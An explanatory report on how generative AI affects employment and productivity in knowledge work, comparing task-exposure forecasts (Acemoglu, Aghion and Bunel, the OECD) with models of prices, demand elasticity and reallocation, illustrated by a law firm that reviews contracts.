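# Task Substitution and Indirect Effects in the Economics of Automating Knowledge Work

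## What counts as a direct or an indirect effect

Knowledge work is paid work whose main input is thinking, writing, analysing or deciding, as in law, software, accounting and management. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, code or images on request, can now do parts of this work. Economists disagree about how to work out what this means for employment and pay. Some count the tasks that AI could take over. Others try to trace how prices, wages, hiring and the design of jobs respond afterwards. The two approaches can give opposite answers for the same occupation, largely because they count different effects.

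### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a unit of work that produces some output, such as checking whether a lease allows subletting. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Research on AI and employment has moved from whole jobs to tasks because, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a technology may change one activity a great deal and leave the rest of the job unchanged. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews task-based models in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. The firm therefore uses AI for a task only if AI can do it and using it saves money, after the firm pays for the software and for someone to check the results.

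Automation means that AI performs a task in place of a worker, as when a system answers customers' questions instead of a call-centre agent. Augmentation means that AI raises the output of a worker who still performs the task, as when software lets an accountant get through the same tasks faster. Restrepo and co-authors (2025), in a survey of task models, distinguish both from the creation of new tasks, since each affects the demand for labour differently. In practice, the label often depends on how finely one divides the work. If AI finds the unusual clauses in a contract and a lawyer then judges them, AI has automated the finding and augmented the lawyer. The finding is an example of "task substitution", in which AI does a task that a person used to do. Task substitution is counted on the assumption that prices, wages, output and job design stay as they were.

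Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The best-known version comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a large language model would at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). Human and AI judges graded work activities from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and the researchers then added up the grades by occupation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) instead measures the working time that current AI could save. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) estimates the share of a task's content that AI could perform, and warns that exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome".

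Many readers miss that warning. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author write that people told a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing. Their example is a ranking of occupations that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put online as a weekend project. It soon spread on social media as a guide to which jobs would vanish. The scores were quick AI-generated ratings of how digital each job is, and Karpathy's page included the caveat.

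### Three orders of effect

The direct, or first-order, effect is the change in the human labour needed for the affected tasks before anything else responds. Second-order effects are the responses of prices, wages, output, hiring and job design in the firms and markets where the direct effect occurs. Third-order effects are what those responses cause elsewhere or later, for instance in other occupations, total spending or the training of the next cohort. Indirect effects include both second-order and third-order effects.

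Economists have no agreed definition of these terms, and the one above is just how this report uses them. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) define the direct effect as the whole change in employment in the industry where a technology improves. This includes the effect of any extra output the industry sells once its prices fall, which this report counts as second-order. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a study of AI and employment between 2010 and 2023, uses a much narrower definition of "direct". It counts even the effort a worker moves from an automated task to other tasks in the same job as indirect.

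The same terms have different meanings outside economics. Kiesler (1986), in *The hidden messages in computer networks*, also divided the effects of technology into three orders: the planned gain in efficiency, the temporary adjustments, and the lasting social changes that nobody intended. For the elevator, these were the skyscraper, early passengers' fear of stepping into a dangling cage, and buildings full of neighbours who do not know one another. Kiesler sorted effects by intention and permanence, whereas the orders used here count steps of causation. In mathematics, a "second-order" term becomes negligible when a change is small, but the second-order effects of AI on employment may be larger than the first-order effect.

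### A firm that reviews contracts

Suppose a law firm reviews contracts for business clients. Junior lawyers read each contract and list the risks, and a senior lawyer signs off. The firm buys an AI system, and the first-order effect is that the human time per review halves.

Halving is a modest assumption compared with the test results. Discover Magazine's *Robolawyers Are As Good As Humans, Say Researchers* reported an early comparison in which junior lawyers took an average of 56 minutes per contract, at a cost of about $74, while the fastest model took less than a minute. The models matched or beat the lawyers' precision in identifying legal issues but were slightly worse at finding the exact passages. A working firm would save less than this, because a lawyer still has to read the output and take responsibility for it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan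 and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, found that law students with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. A later trial with newer systems, described in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), found significant gains in quality as well.

A count of replaceable tasks captures the loss of half the reviewing hours, but not the changes that follow at the firm and among its clients. Because each review now costs less to produce and rival firms can buy similar software, the price falls. Some businesses that used to sign routine contracts unread start sending them for review, so the number of reviews rises. Inside the firm, the partners redesign the junior job around checking the system's output and hire fewer graduates, because that is easier than dismissing staff. These are all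 second-order effects, and they partly offset each other, since the extra contracts create more work for reviewers in general but the new staffing plan leaves less of it for beginners.

Some reports from the legal trade describe similar changes. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) reports that MinterEllison became the first major Australian law firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Neither report establishes how much of the change AI caused. Firms may cut support posts first in any lean period, and they may be more comfortable citing new technology than weak demand for their services.

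Third-order effects are those that reach beyond the firm. If the firm lays off reviewers, they apply for other office jobs, perhaps in compliance or insurance claims, and the extra applicants hold down pay in offices that may not use AI. Clients who now pay less per contract spend the difference on something else, which creates work for other people. The effect on training is slower. Lawyers have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI now does, and a profession that hires fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced people in ten or fifteen years. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue in *The training crisis*, an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, that AI is taking over exactly the work that trains young lawyers. In a companion essay, *From up or out to up and out*, they ask where firms can go once AI automates the junior work at the base of the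 pyramid. Firms that move upmarket will compete with the Big Four accounting firms, companies' in-house lawyers and new firms built around AI, all of which already work there.

### Why the direct effect does not settle employment

Whether the firm ends up with more or fewer reviewers depends heavily on how its clients respond to a lower price. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If each contract takes half as many hours, the firm needs the same total hours when clients send twice as many contracts, more when they send more than that, and fewer when they send less, but the first-order effect is the same in all three cases.

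Imas and a co-author argue that two jobs with the same exposure score can face opposite risks, depending on demand, on how the tasks within each job fit together, and on how much a firm gains by automating them. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use two technologies to illustrate the point about how tasks fit together. Automatic switching took over the work of telephone operators, and demand for operators dropped sharply. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists takes over one narrow task and frees time for the others, so demand for their labour falls less and can even rise.

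Data on entire industries show the same gap between parts and whole. Autor and Salomons compared 28 industries in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. Where total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew faster, employment fell relative to other industries. Yet total employment grew in all of the countries, whereas extending the industry pattern to the whole economy would have predicted a decline. Autor and Salomons treat this contrast as a warning against extrapolating from first-order relationships. The warning is a good one, but it settles little about AI in particular, because the data end well before generative AI and the productivity measure combines every source of progress. New kinds of work also make the overall effect on employment hard to predict. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the emergence of new tasks among the factors that determine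 whether a technology creates or destroys jobs, and they knew of no academic study that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

### What the two sides disagree about

The best argument for counting tasks is that someone can check the count. A firm can find out within weeks whether AI halves the time its lawyers spend on a contract. Even Autor and Salomons, who study indirect effects, call direct effects "often readily observable" and say indirect ones are harder to observe and quantify. Counting tasks also requires few guesses about how clients, employers and workers will behave.

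An exposure index holds a great deal fixed, including the list of tasks itself. Lund and colleagues point out that the 2023 scores measured something fairly narrow, whether GPT-4 could do economically valuable tasks, and that policymakers now use them to decide which workers and regions need protection. Researchers still use those scores in employment studies in 2026, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* largely tries to measure how much the answer depends on choices made in building the index.

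Analyses of indirect effects differ in how much of the economy they allow to adjust. A partial-equilibrium analysis follows one market and holds the rest of the economy fixed. It might estimate the new price and volume of contract reviews while taking lawyers' wages as given. In a general-equilibrium analysis, all prices, wages and quantities adjust together, so laid-off reviewers add to the number of applicants in other occupations. This requires more assumptions. Even the deliberately simple general-equilibrium model in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) depends on three elasticities: how easily firms swap workers for machines, how strongly buyers respond to prices, and how readily workers change occupation. If buyers respond more strongly than firms substitute, cheaper machines raise the demand for workers in the occupation; otherwise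 they lower it. An error in one of these elasticities may therefore give the estimated effect the wrong sign.

Standard task models also handle time poorly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that these models compare the economy before and after a change and assume that displaced workers move smoothly into other work. In practice, workers spend time unemployed, lack the skills for the available jobs, or face wages that do not adjust.

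Some of the uncertainty in these larger models comes from the task estimates they use. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) simulated the effects of generative AI on a whole economy. The gain in GDP roughly doubled when they allowed for more tasks with extreme productivity gains, while the usual assumptions about substitution mattered less. A general-equilibrium study therefore includes the errors in its task count and adds further uncertain steps, so its results may be less reliable than the task count alone. The disagreement is over whether the responses are large and predictable enough that ignoring them causes more error than estimating them badly.

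No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Task scores can show how much work AI could do, and experiments can measure how much time people save, or how much their work improves, when they use it. Theory can identify the conditions under which employment rises or falls, and so which quantities are worth measuring. Simulations of the whole economy can estimate the size of the effects, provided their assumptions hold.

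Payroll records, official registers and surveys can show whether hiring and pay have changed. Most studies of this kind compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they miss any effect that is the same for both groups, which economists call the missing intercept. For example, if cheaper legal services led to more spending and hiring everywhere, such a study would not detect it. Evidence from earlier technologies covers decades of responses, although the machines were different. Comparing old forecasts with what happened gives some idea of whether the people who counted tasks or the people who traced consequences were more accurate.

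## Forecasts that score tasks and add up the savings

The most direct way to turn exposure scores into a forecast is to multiply the share of work that AI affects by the cost savings on that work. Economists using almost the same formula reach very different totals. The best-known forecast is a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years, and one recent version gives 20%. Most of the difference comes from the numbers they put into the formula, starting with the share of work they count as exposed.

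### How researchers score exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), the study behind most later scores, sorts the tasks in O\*NET into four classes by whether a language model can halve the time a worker needs, and what it requires to do so. In class E0, the model cannot halve the time. In E1, a general-purpose model can do it alone, in E2 it needs extra software built around it, and in E3 it needs to interpret images. Summarising a lease pasted into a chatbot is an E1 task. Checking the lease against a law firm's archive of past deals would be E2, because someone must first connect the model to the archive. The usual scoring counts an E1 task as one, an E2 or E3 task as a half, and an E0 task as zero, then averages over the tasks in an occupation.

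The half weight is a convention for how much credit a task should get today for a speed-up that depends on software a firm may not have. *Who Counts as Exposed?* argues that no data can settle what the weight should be. The 2023 scores put 13.5% of tasks in E1 and 41.4% in E2 or E3, so the exposed share of tasks is 13.5% if the software-dependent tasks get no credit and about 55% if they get full credit. The number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 is 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

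The same researchers used seven AI models to rate all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks again under a 2026 definition of exposure, which assumes a system that can browse the web and operate office software. Most of the models put more tasks in E1 than the 2023 study had, but only 12% to 24% in the classes that need further software or image recognition. The ranking of occupations changed little overall, although some scores changed a lot. In a version also fitted to records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

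Some of the instability comes from using a language model to label the tasks. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied only the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. More than 20% of the labels changed when the model received only the task description, compared with fewer than 1.6% when it also received news reports, research abstracts and facts about working conditions.

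A stable label can still be wrong, and press coverage of AI is often promotional. The team's later results in *Who Counts as Exposed?* are also less favourable to the added evidence, which mainly lowered the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. People were already using Claude for 1,288 of the tasks in the comparison, and the fitted index rated 304 of those as unexposed. Many of these 304 tasks include some drafting but consist mostly of other work, so AI can help workers with a low-scoring task even if it doesn't halve the total time.

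### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used the 2023 scores to forecast total factor productivity (TFP). The paper first circulated in 2024, and its inputs describe the AI systems of 2023.

The calculation starts from the estimate that about 20% of labour tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI. Firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy's work. On that work AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up only a little more than half of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The product is

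0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years. An economy that would have produced $100 of goods and services produces $100.66 with the same labour and capital. Spread over the decade, this adds less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth.

Acemoglu thinks even this forecast is too high. Early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have an objective measure of success. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no such measure, as when a lawyer advises a client whether to settle. When he assumes smaller savings on these harder tasks, the forecast falls to less than 0.53%.

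The 23% and 27% figures come from narrow sources, and neither describes knowledge work in general. The 23% comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) on computer vision, software that interprets images, and reflects costs at the time. The 27% is the average gain from two experiments, 40% in professional writing and 14% in a customer-service centre.

The inputs are also not fully consistent. A task counts as exposed only if AI could at least halve the time it takes, but the formula uses a labour saving of 27%. Using 50% instead would nearly double the result, to about 1.2%. The lower figure is defensible, because the graders judged what was possible while the experiments measured what workers achieved. But since both values are reasonable, the forecast is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

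### Why similar formulas give larger totals

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and the 57% labour share of costs but replaced the other three inputs. They took 60% of tasks as exposed, 50% of those as profitable to automate, and a labour saving of 40%. The product is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The higher exposure share multiplies the result by three, the higher profitability share by a little more than two, and the larger labour saving by about one and a half.

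The change to profitability is the easiest of the three to defend. Keeping the share at 23% for a decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper, but computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. At that rate, Svanberg and colleagues' projections imply that about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. This change alone would raise Acemoglu's total to about 1.4%. The 60% exposure figure is harder to defend because it comes from a study that scored human abilities instead of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of tasks resembles the exposed share of GDP. They treat 0.68 as the middle of a range from 0.07 to 1.24, so the formula alone does not narrow the estimate much.

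The OECD's 2024 paper *Miracle or Myth?* applied the method industry by industry. It estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in TFP growth, and 0.4 to 0.9 points in the growth of labour productivity, or output per unit of labour. Labour productivity rises faster because firms also invest more when production becomes more efficient, so a labour-productivity forecast is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's TFP forecast.

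Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the OECD work to more countries. They multiplied an average gain of 30% by each industry's exposure and by the share of firms likely to use AI in their core business. This adoption share replaces Acemoglu's profitability estimate. They expect it to reach 30% to 60% in the United States by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads as slowly as electricity did or as fast as mobile phones. They forecast that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, which have large finance and professional-services industries, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan.

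The OECD figures are also higher because Filippucci and colleagues apply the 30% to capital as well as labour, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, applies the savings to labour costs only. Including capital makes the gain about three-quarters larger than applying the savings only to labour's 57% share. The assumption is plausible for a desk that someone else can use in the afternoon, but less so for an office lease that runs for years.

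### Newer inputs

More recent estimates tend to use a higher exposed share or a larger gain per task. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published in September 2025, classed 40% of labour income as potentially exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's share. It kept his assumption that firms will not find it profitable to automate everything AI could do.

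Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran an experiment to replace the old estimate of time savings. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute in base pay because they finished faster, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected this trend to the middle of the coming decade, when workers with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as workers without it. Putting that into Acemoglu's framework, with the exposed share unchanged and no deduction for unprofitable tasks, gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

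That total depends on an arithmetic error. Acemoglu's formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%, but Merali enters the 175% productivity gain instead. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64%. With that figure the total is about 7%, or about 12% if calculated in logarithms, as is usual for large changes. Restoring the 23% factor for profitability would bring either total below 3%. Merali drops this factor because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. That is a fair objection to a number taken from computer vision, but firms also pay to install the software and check its output.

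Forecasts can also use records of actual AI use. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares the methods, reports that Anthropic applied the same task-based framework to people's use of Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Such data are current and cover a wide range of work, but people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with, so the average saving in these data may overstate what AI would save on other exposed tasks.

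| Forecast | Work exposed | Exposed work on which firms use AI | Gain entered per task | Productivity gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27%, labour only | 0.07 points (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40%, labour only | 0.68 points (TFP) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | about 10–80%, by industry | about 15–60%, by country and scenario | 30%, labour and capital | 0.2–1.3 points (labour productivity) |
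| Merali, as published | 20% | 100% | 175%, labour only | about 2 points |

### Why adding up the savings can work

Economists justify this kind of sum with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It assumes competitive markets in which labour and capital already go to their most valuable uses. If one producer becomes slightly more efficient, TFP rises by the size of the improvement multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. For tasks, the multiplier is the task's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

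Suppose contract review becomes cheaper and a few reviewers move to compliance work. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth the same in both places, because otherwise people would already have moved. Shifting a few more hours therefore changes total output very little. The original saving, valued at the old prices, is almost the whole gain, so the forecaster does not need to know who moved or how many more contracts clients sent.

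This is a strong argument for counting tasks to forecast total output, but not to forecast employment. The number of contract reviewers depends on the movements that cancel out in the total, so even an accurate forecast of TFP leaves open whether that number doubles or halves. The theorem also takes total labour and capital as given. If the displaced reviewers stay unemployed, output per hour rises, but people work fewer hours and total output may fall.

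The argument fails even for small improvements when markets have monopolies, taxes or restrictive licences. If licensing keeps lawyers scarce, an extra hour of legal work may be worth more than an hour elsewhere, and bringing more people into the field raises output by more than the theorem predicts, while pushing people out has the opposite effect. In *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2020) derived a formula that adds the gain or loss from such movements to the theorem's estimate. They attributed about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and the mid-2010s to better allocation of resources, as activity moved towards firms that charged high markups and had been producing too little. The effect of reallocation on that scale could easily be larger than the entire gain in a task-based forecast of less than 1%.

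### When the savings are large

The theorem is also an approximation for small changes, because it multiplies each saving by the task's present share of spending, and a large saving changes that share. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Farhi worked out the next term, which measures how the shares shift. Its size depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers or firms replace one input with another when relative prices change.

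Suppose drafting documents and meeting clients each account for half of production costs, and AI lowers the cost of drafting only. Firms can easily replace meetings with documents if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, but not if it is 0.5. Hulten's rule, applied in logarithms, gives the same estimate of the total saving in both cases.

| Fall in the cost of one half | Output by Hulten's rule | Exact output, elasticity 0.5 | Exact output, elasticity 2 |
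|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.8% more | 11.5% more | 12.5% more |
| 50% | 41% more | 37% more | 50% more |
| 99% | 10 times as much | 3.3 times as much | 50.5 times as much |

For a 20% fall, the rule is nearly right whatever the elasticity. For a 99% fall, it is wrong by a factor of three in one case and five in the other. When the elasticity is 0.5, the 99% fall shrinks drafting from half of all costs to about 9%. Almost all the remaining cost is then in the meetings, so further savings on drafting add little, and even free drafting would raise output only fourfold. The second-order term corrects the estimate almost perfectly for the 20% fall, but for the 99% fall it gives too low a figure, 2.7 times the original output. A forecast of very large savings therefore needs the full model.

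Baqaee and Farhi's second-order term is part of a mathematical approximation, which is different from a second-order effect in the causal sense, though the two overlap. The shift of spending away from drafting is a causal response, and in an efficient economy it affects total output only through the second-order term. But it immediately affects the number of people who draft documents.

Acemoglu applies the rule to a 14.4% saving on less than 5% of the economy, which is small enough that changes in spending shares would make little difference. His low total therefore comes from his inputs and from the effects he excludes. The approximation matters more for forecasts in which AI does most cognitive work at almost no cost. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) allows spending shares to change in a model of 65 US industries and finds that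 AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. It also examines the Baumol effect, in which industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall productivity growth.

### What the sum leaves out

Forecasters who add up savings from exposure scores assume that firms will keep organising work the same way. Aghion and Bunel give electricity as a counterexample. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. Large gains came only after each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor. A forecaster who had measured the savings from driving the old shaft with electricity would have missed most of the benefit. The same may be true of a law firm that uses AI to speed up its current contract review procedure, but we can't infer from electricity how much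 reorganisation will add this time or how soon.

Acemoglu recognises several further channels, including the creation of new tasks for people, but gives reasons for leaving them out of the main estimate. He accepts that new tasks could raise productivity and wages by more than savings on old ones, but argues that some of the tasks AI creates will be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. In an illustration based on research into social media, such tasks add about 2% to GDP and reduce welfare by 0.72%. This is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of welfare, but a weaker reason to leave useful new tasks out of a productivity forecast, because AI can create both harmful and useful tasks at the same time.

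A second omission is improvement in work that machines already do. Acemoglu sets this aside because generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier software and robots took over. Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, suggest why it matters. If firms switch from a worker to a machine as soon as the two cost the same, the switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes afterwards as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. In their historical estimates, the machine's rate of improvement is higher by at least five percentage points a year. A saving measured once, in an experiment with a 2023 model, leaves out all later improvement, which is a more basic problem than the choice between 27% and 40%.

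The omission with the largest potential effect is faster science. Cheaper production raises the level of output once, and growth returns to its old rate when every firm has adopted AI. Aghion and Bunel point out that the growth rate itself may stay higher if AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but they also leave this out of their figures. Acemoglu leaves it out because he does not expect large scientific advances from AI to affect the economy within ten years. That delay is plausible, since new materials and drugs need testing and manufacture before they raise productivity, but he made the judgement in 2024 about a technology that was changing quickly.

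Economists who model research also disagree about how much slow steps would hold it back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Jones (2025) in which steps that AI cannot speed up, such as a long laboratory trial, become bottlenecks for the whole process. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through research fast enough. These results depend on how fast automation spreads through research, which occupational exposure scores do not measure.

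A task-based model can also predict indirect effects, beyond the total savings. Acemoglu uses the same framework to study investment, wages and inequality. He finds that AI may increase inequality even if it makes low-skilled workers more productive, because the extra output can push down the price of what they produce. He also predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income, but will raise inequality among workers less than earlier automation did because its effects are spread more evenly across groups. These predictions depend on how prices and demand respond, as well as on the number of exposed tasks.

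## Models of prices, demand and movement between occupations

Hulten's theorem applies only to total output, so forecasts of employment or pay still have to account for where displaced workers go and how much more clients buy when work gets cheaper. Economists have models of both responses.

### Three forces on the demand for labour

In the standard task model, technology changes the demand for labour in three ways. Displacement is the work people lose when firms give their tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the work people gain in the remaining tasks because cheaper production leads to more output. New tasks also create work for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the "reinstatement effect" and treat as offsetting displacement.

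At the law firm that reviews contracts, displacement occurs when AI takes over reading from junior lawyers. The productivity effect occurs when lower prices bring in more contracts, each of which still needs a senior lawyer's signature. The firm might also take on a new task, such as auditing the AI systems that clients use to draft their own contracts. Displacement is the first-order effect, and the other two are indirect.

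Workers' total pay across the economy equals output multiplied by labour's share of it. This identity shows how large the indirect effects of automation must be to keep total pay from falling. Suppose output is $100 and labour receives $60. If automation cuts labour's share to 57%, output must rise to about $105.30 for workers to still receive $60. If output rises by less than that, total pay falls even though the economy produces more.

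Displacement can be large even when the productivity effect is small. Suppose a lawyer's part in a review costs $100. An AI system that does the same work for $95 displaces as much labour as one that does it for $10, but it saves $5 instead of $90, so it does much less to lower prices and bring in new business. On this reasoning, AI that is barely good enough to replace people can be worse for them than AI that is far better at the same tasks, though the better AI would probably take over more tasks too.

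Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, estimated two of the forces from US data for 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born abroad. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups, and its members worked 8.2% fewer hours. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5% and its hours rose 26%. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the change in wage differences among the groups.

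These figures support the claim that the loss and creation of tasks matter. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the figures leave out the productivity effect, which is part of the missing intercept, so a group whose relative wage fell by 12% may have lost less than that in real terms, or even gained.

It is uncertain whether new tasks will help workers as much this time. In the model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, because Acemoglu and Restrepo define them as tasks that people do better than machines. This effect would be weaker if an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a person. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the effect had already weakened before generative AI arrived. They attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

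### How much of the saving reaches buyers

The productivity effect on a single occupation depends on the elasticity of demand. Let *a* be the labour each review needs after the firm adopts AI, as a fraction of what it needed before, and let *p* be the new price as a fraction of the old one. If the elasticity ε is constant, the number of reviews is multiplied by *p* to the power −ε, and

employment = *a* × *p*^(−ε).

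In the first three rows of this table, AI halves both the labour and the price.

| Labour per review | Price | Elasticity | Number of reviews | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.71 | 0.85 |

In the last row, buyers respond as strongly as in the row above, but the price falls by only 30%, so employment drops by 15% instead of rising by 41%. The price can fall this little even if the firm passes its whole saving on to buyers. If lawyers' pay makes up 60% of the cost of a review, and rent, insurance and software make up the rest, halving the lawyers' time lowers the total cost by 30%. The price may fall even less if the firm keeps part of the saving as profit or pays it to the AI supplier.

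The rule that employment grows when the elasticity exceeds one therefore holds only if the price falls in proportion to the labour. With a price of 0.7, the elasticity would have to be about 1.94 to keep employment unchanged. Employment in two occupations with the same exposure and equally responsive clients can move in opposite directions because one has more competition or lower overheads.

The same arithmetic applies to augmentation. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that technology that makes workers better at their current tasks can lower their real wages when demand for those tasks is inelastic. Calling a technology "augmentation" therefore does not reliably indicate who benefits.

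### When demand saturates

A constant elasticity of demand simplifies the arithmetic but is unlikely to hold through decades of falling prices. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, built a model in which it changes. The model assumes a competitive market where the price falls in step with the labour needed, so a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by ε − 1 percent, where ε is the elasticity. The elasticity depends on how many uses for the product are still too expensive. For example, people pay almost any price for their first set of clothes, but they buy cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap.

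Suppose, for example, that businesses sign many contracts a year, and that the value of having one reviewed is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. Businesses send a contract for review whenever the review is worth more than its price. Suppose also that the hours per review fall in proportion to the price.

| Price of a review | Share of contracts reviewed | Elasticity at that price | Reviewers' total hours |
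|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 20% | 4 | 100 |
| $400 | 60% | 0.67 | 150 |
| $200 | 80% | 0.25 | 100 |
| $100 | 90% | 0.11 | 56 |

The first halving of the price triples the number of reviews and raises employment by half. The second halving cancels that gain, and the third leaves far fewer hours of work than at the start. Demand saturates because most contracts worth reviewing are already being reviewed, so a further price cut adds few reviews. In this example, employment peaks at a price of $500, where the price elasticity of demand is one.

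Bessen fitted a model of this kind to two centuries of US data on cotton cloth, steel and cars. The estimated elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Later, demand stopped keeping pace with output per worker, and the number of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of the later losses.

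Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", and they depend partly on the form of the model. The estimates assume that the values people place on a product follow a lognormal distribution, which always gives an elasticity above one at high enough prices and below one at low enough prices. The model therefore allows for a rise and fall in employment before any data are fitted, and the data mainly determine its timing. The evidence that demand for these goods eventually saturated is still strong, because it comes directly from consumption.

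The model applies only while people still do part of the work. If AI does the whole review, extra demand creates no work for reviewers. Bessen expected such complete automation to remain rare for ten or twenty years. Automation could explain the disappearance of only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. Bessen also cited software that searches legal documents, which had spread while paralegal employment grew, but recruiters now report a steep fall in paralegal vacancies. Either saturated demand or AI taking over most of the job could explain the fall, and vacancy figures are not enough to tell which.

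Discussions of AI often describe the elastic case as the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently could increase total consumption of it. Steam engines that needed less coal for each job made so many new uses worthwhile that Britain burned more coal. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) argues that AI will expand legal work and create new kinds of it, because lower costs allow clients to buy more.

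The paradox requires the total hours that lawyers work to rise, not just the number of reviews, because lawyers' time takes the place of coal in the analogy. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price produces 41% more reviews but cuts lawyers' total hours by 29%. An article in Fortune (2026) raises the other main doubt, whether cheaper legal memos and consulting presentations will reach people who previously went without or firms will serve the same clients with fewer staff. Chang's argument seems most plausible for small businesses and households that could not afford a lawyer, and weakest for large companies that already send every important contract for review.

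### Work that stays slow and costly

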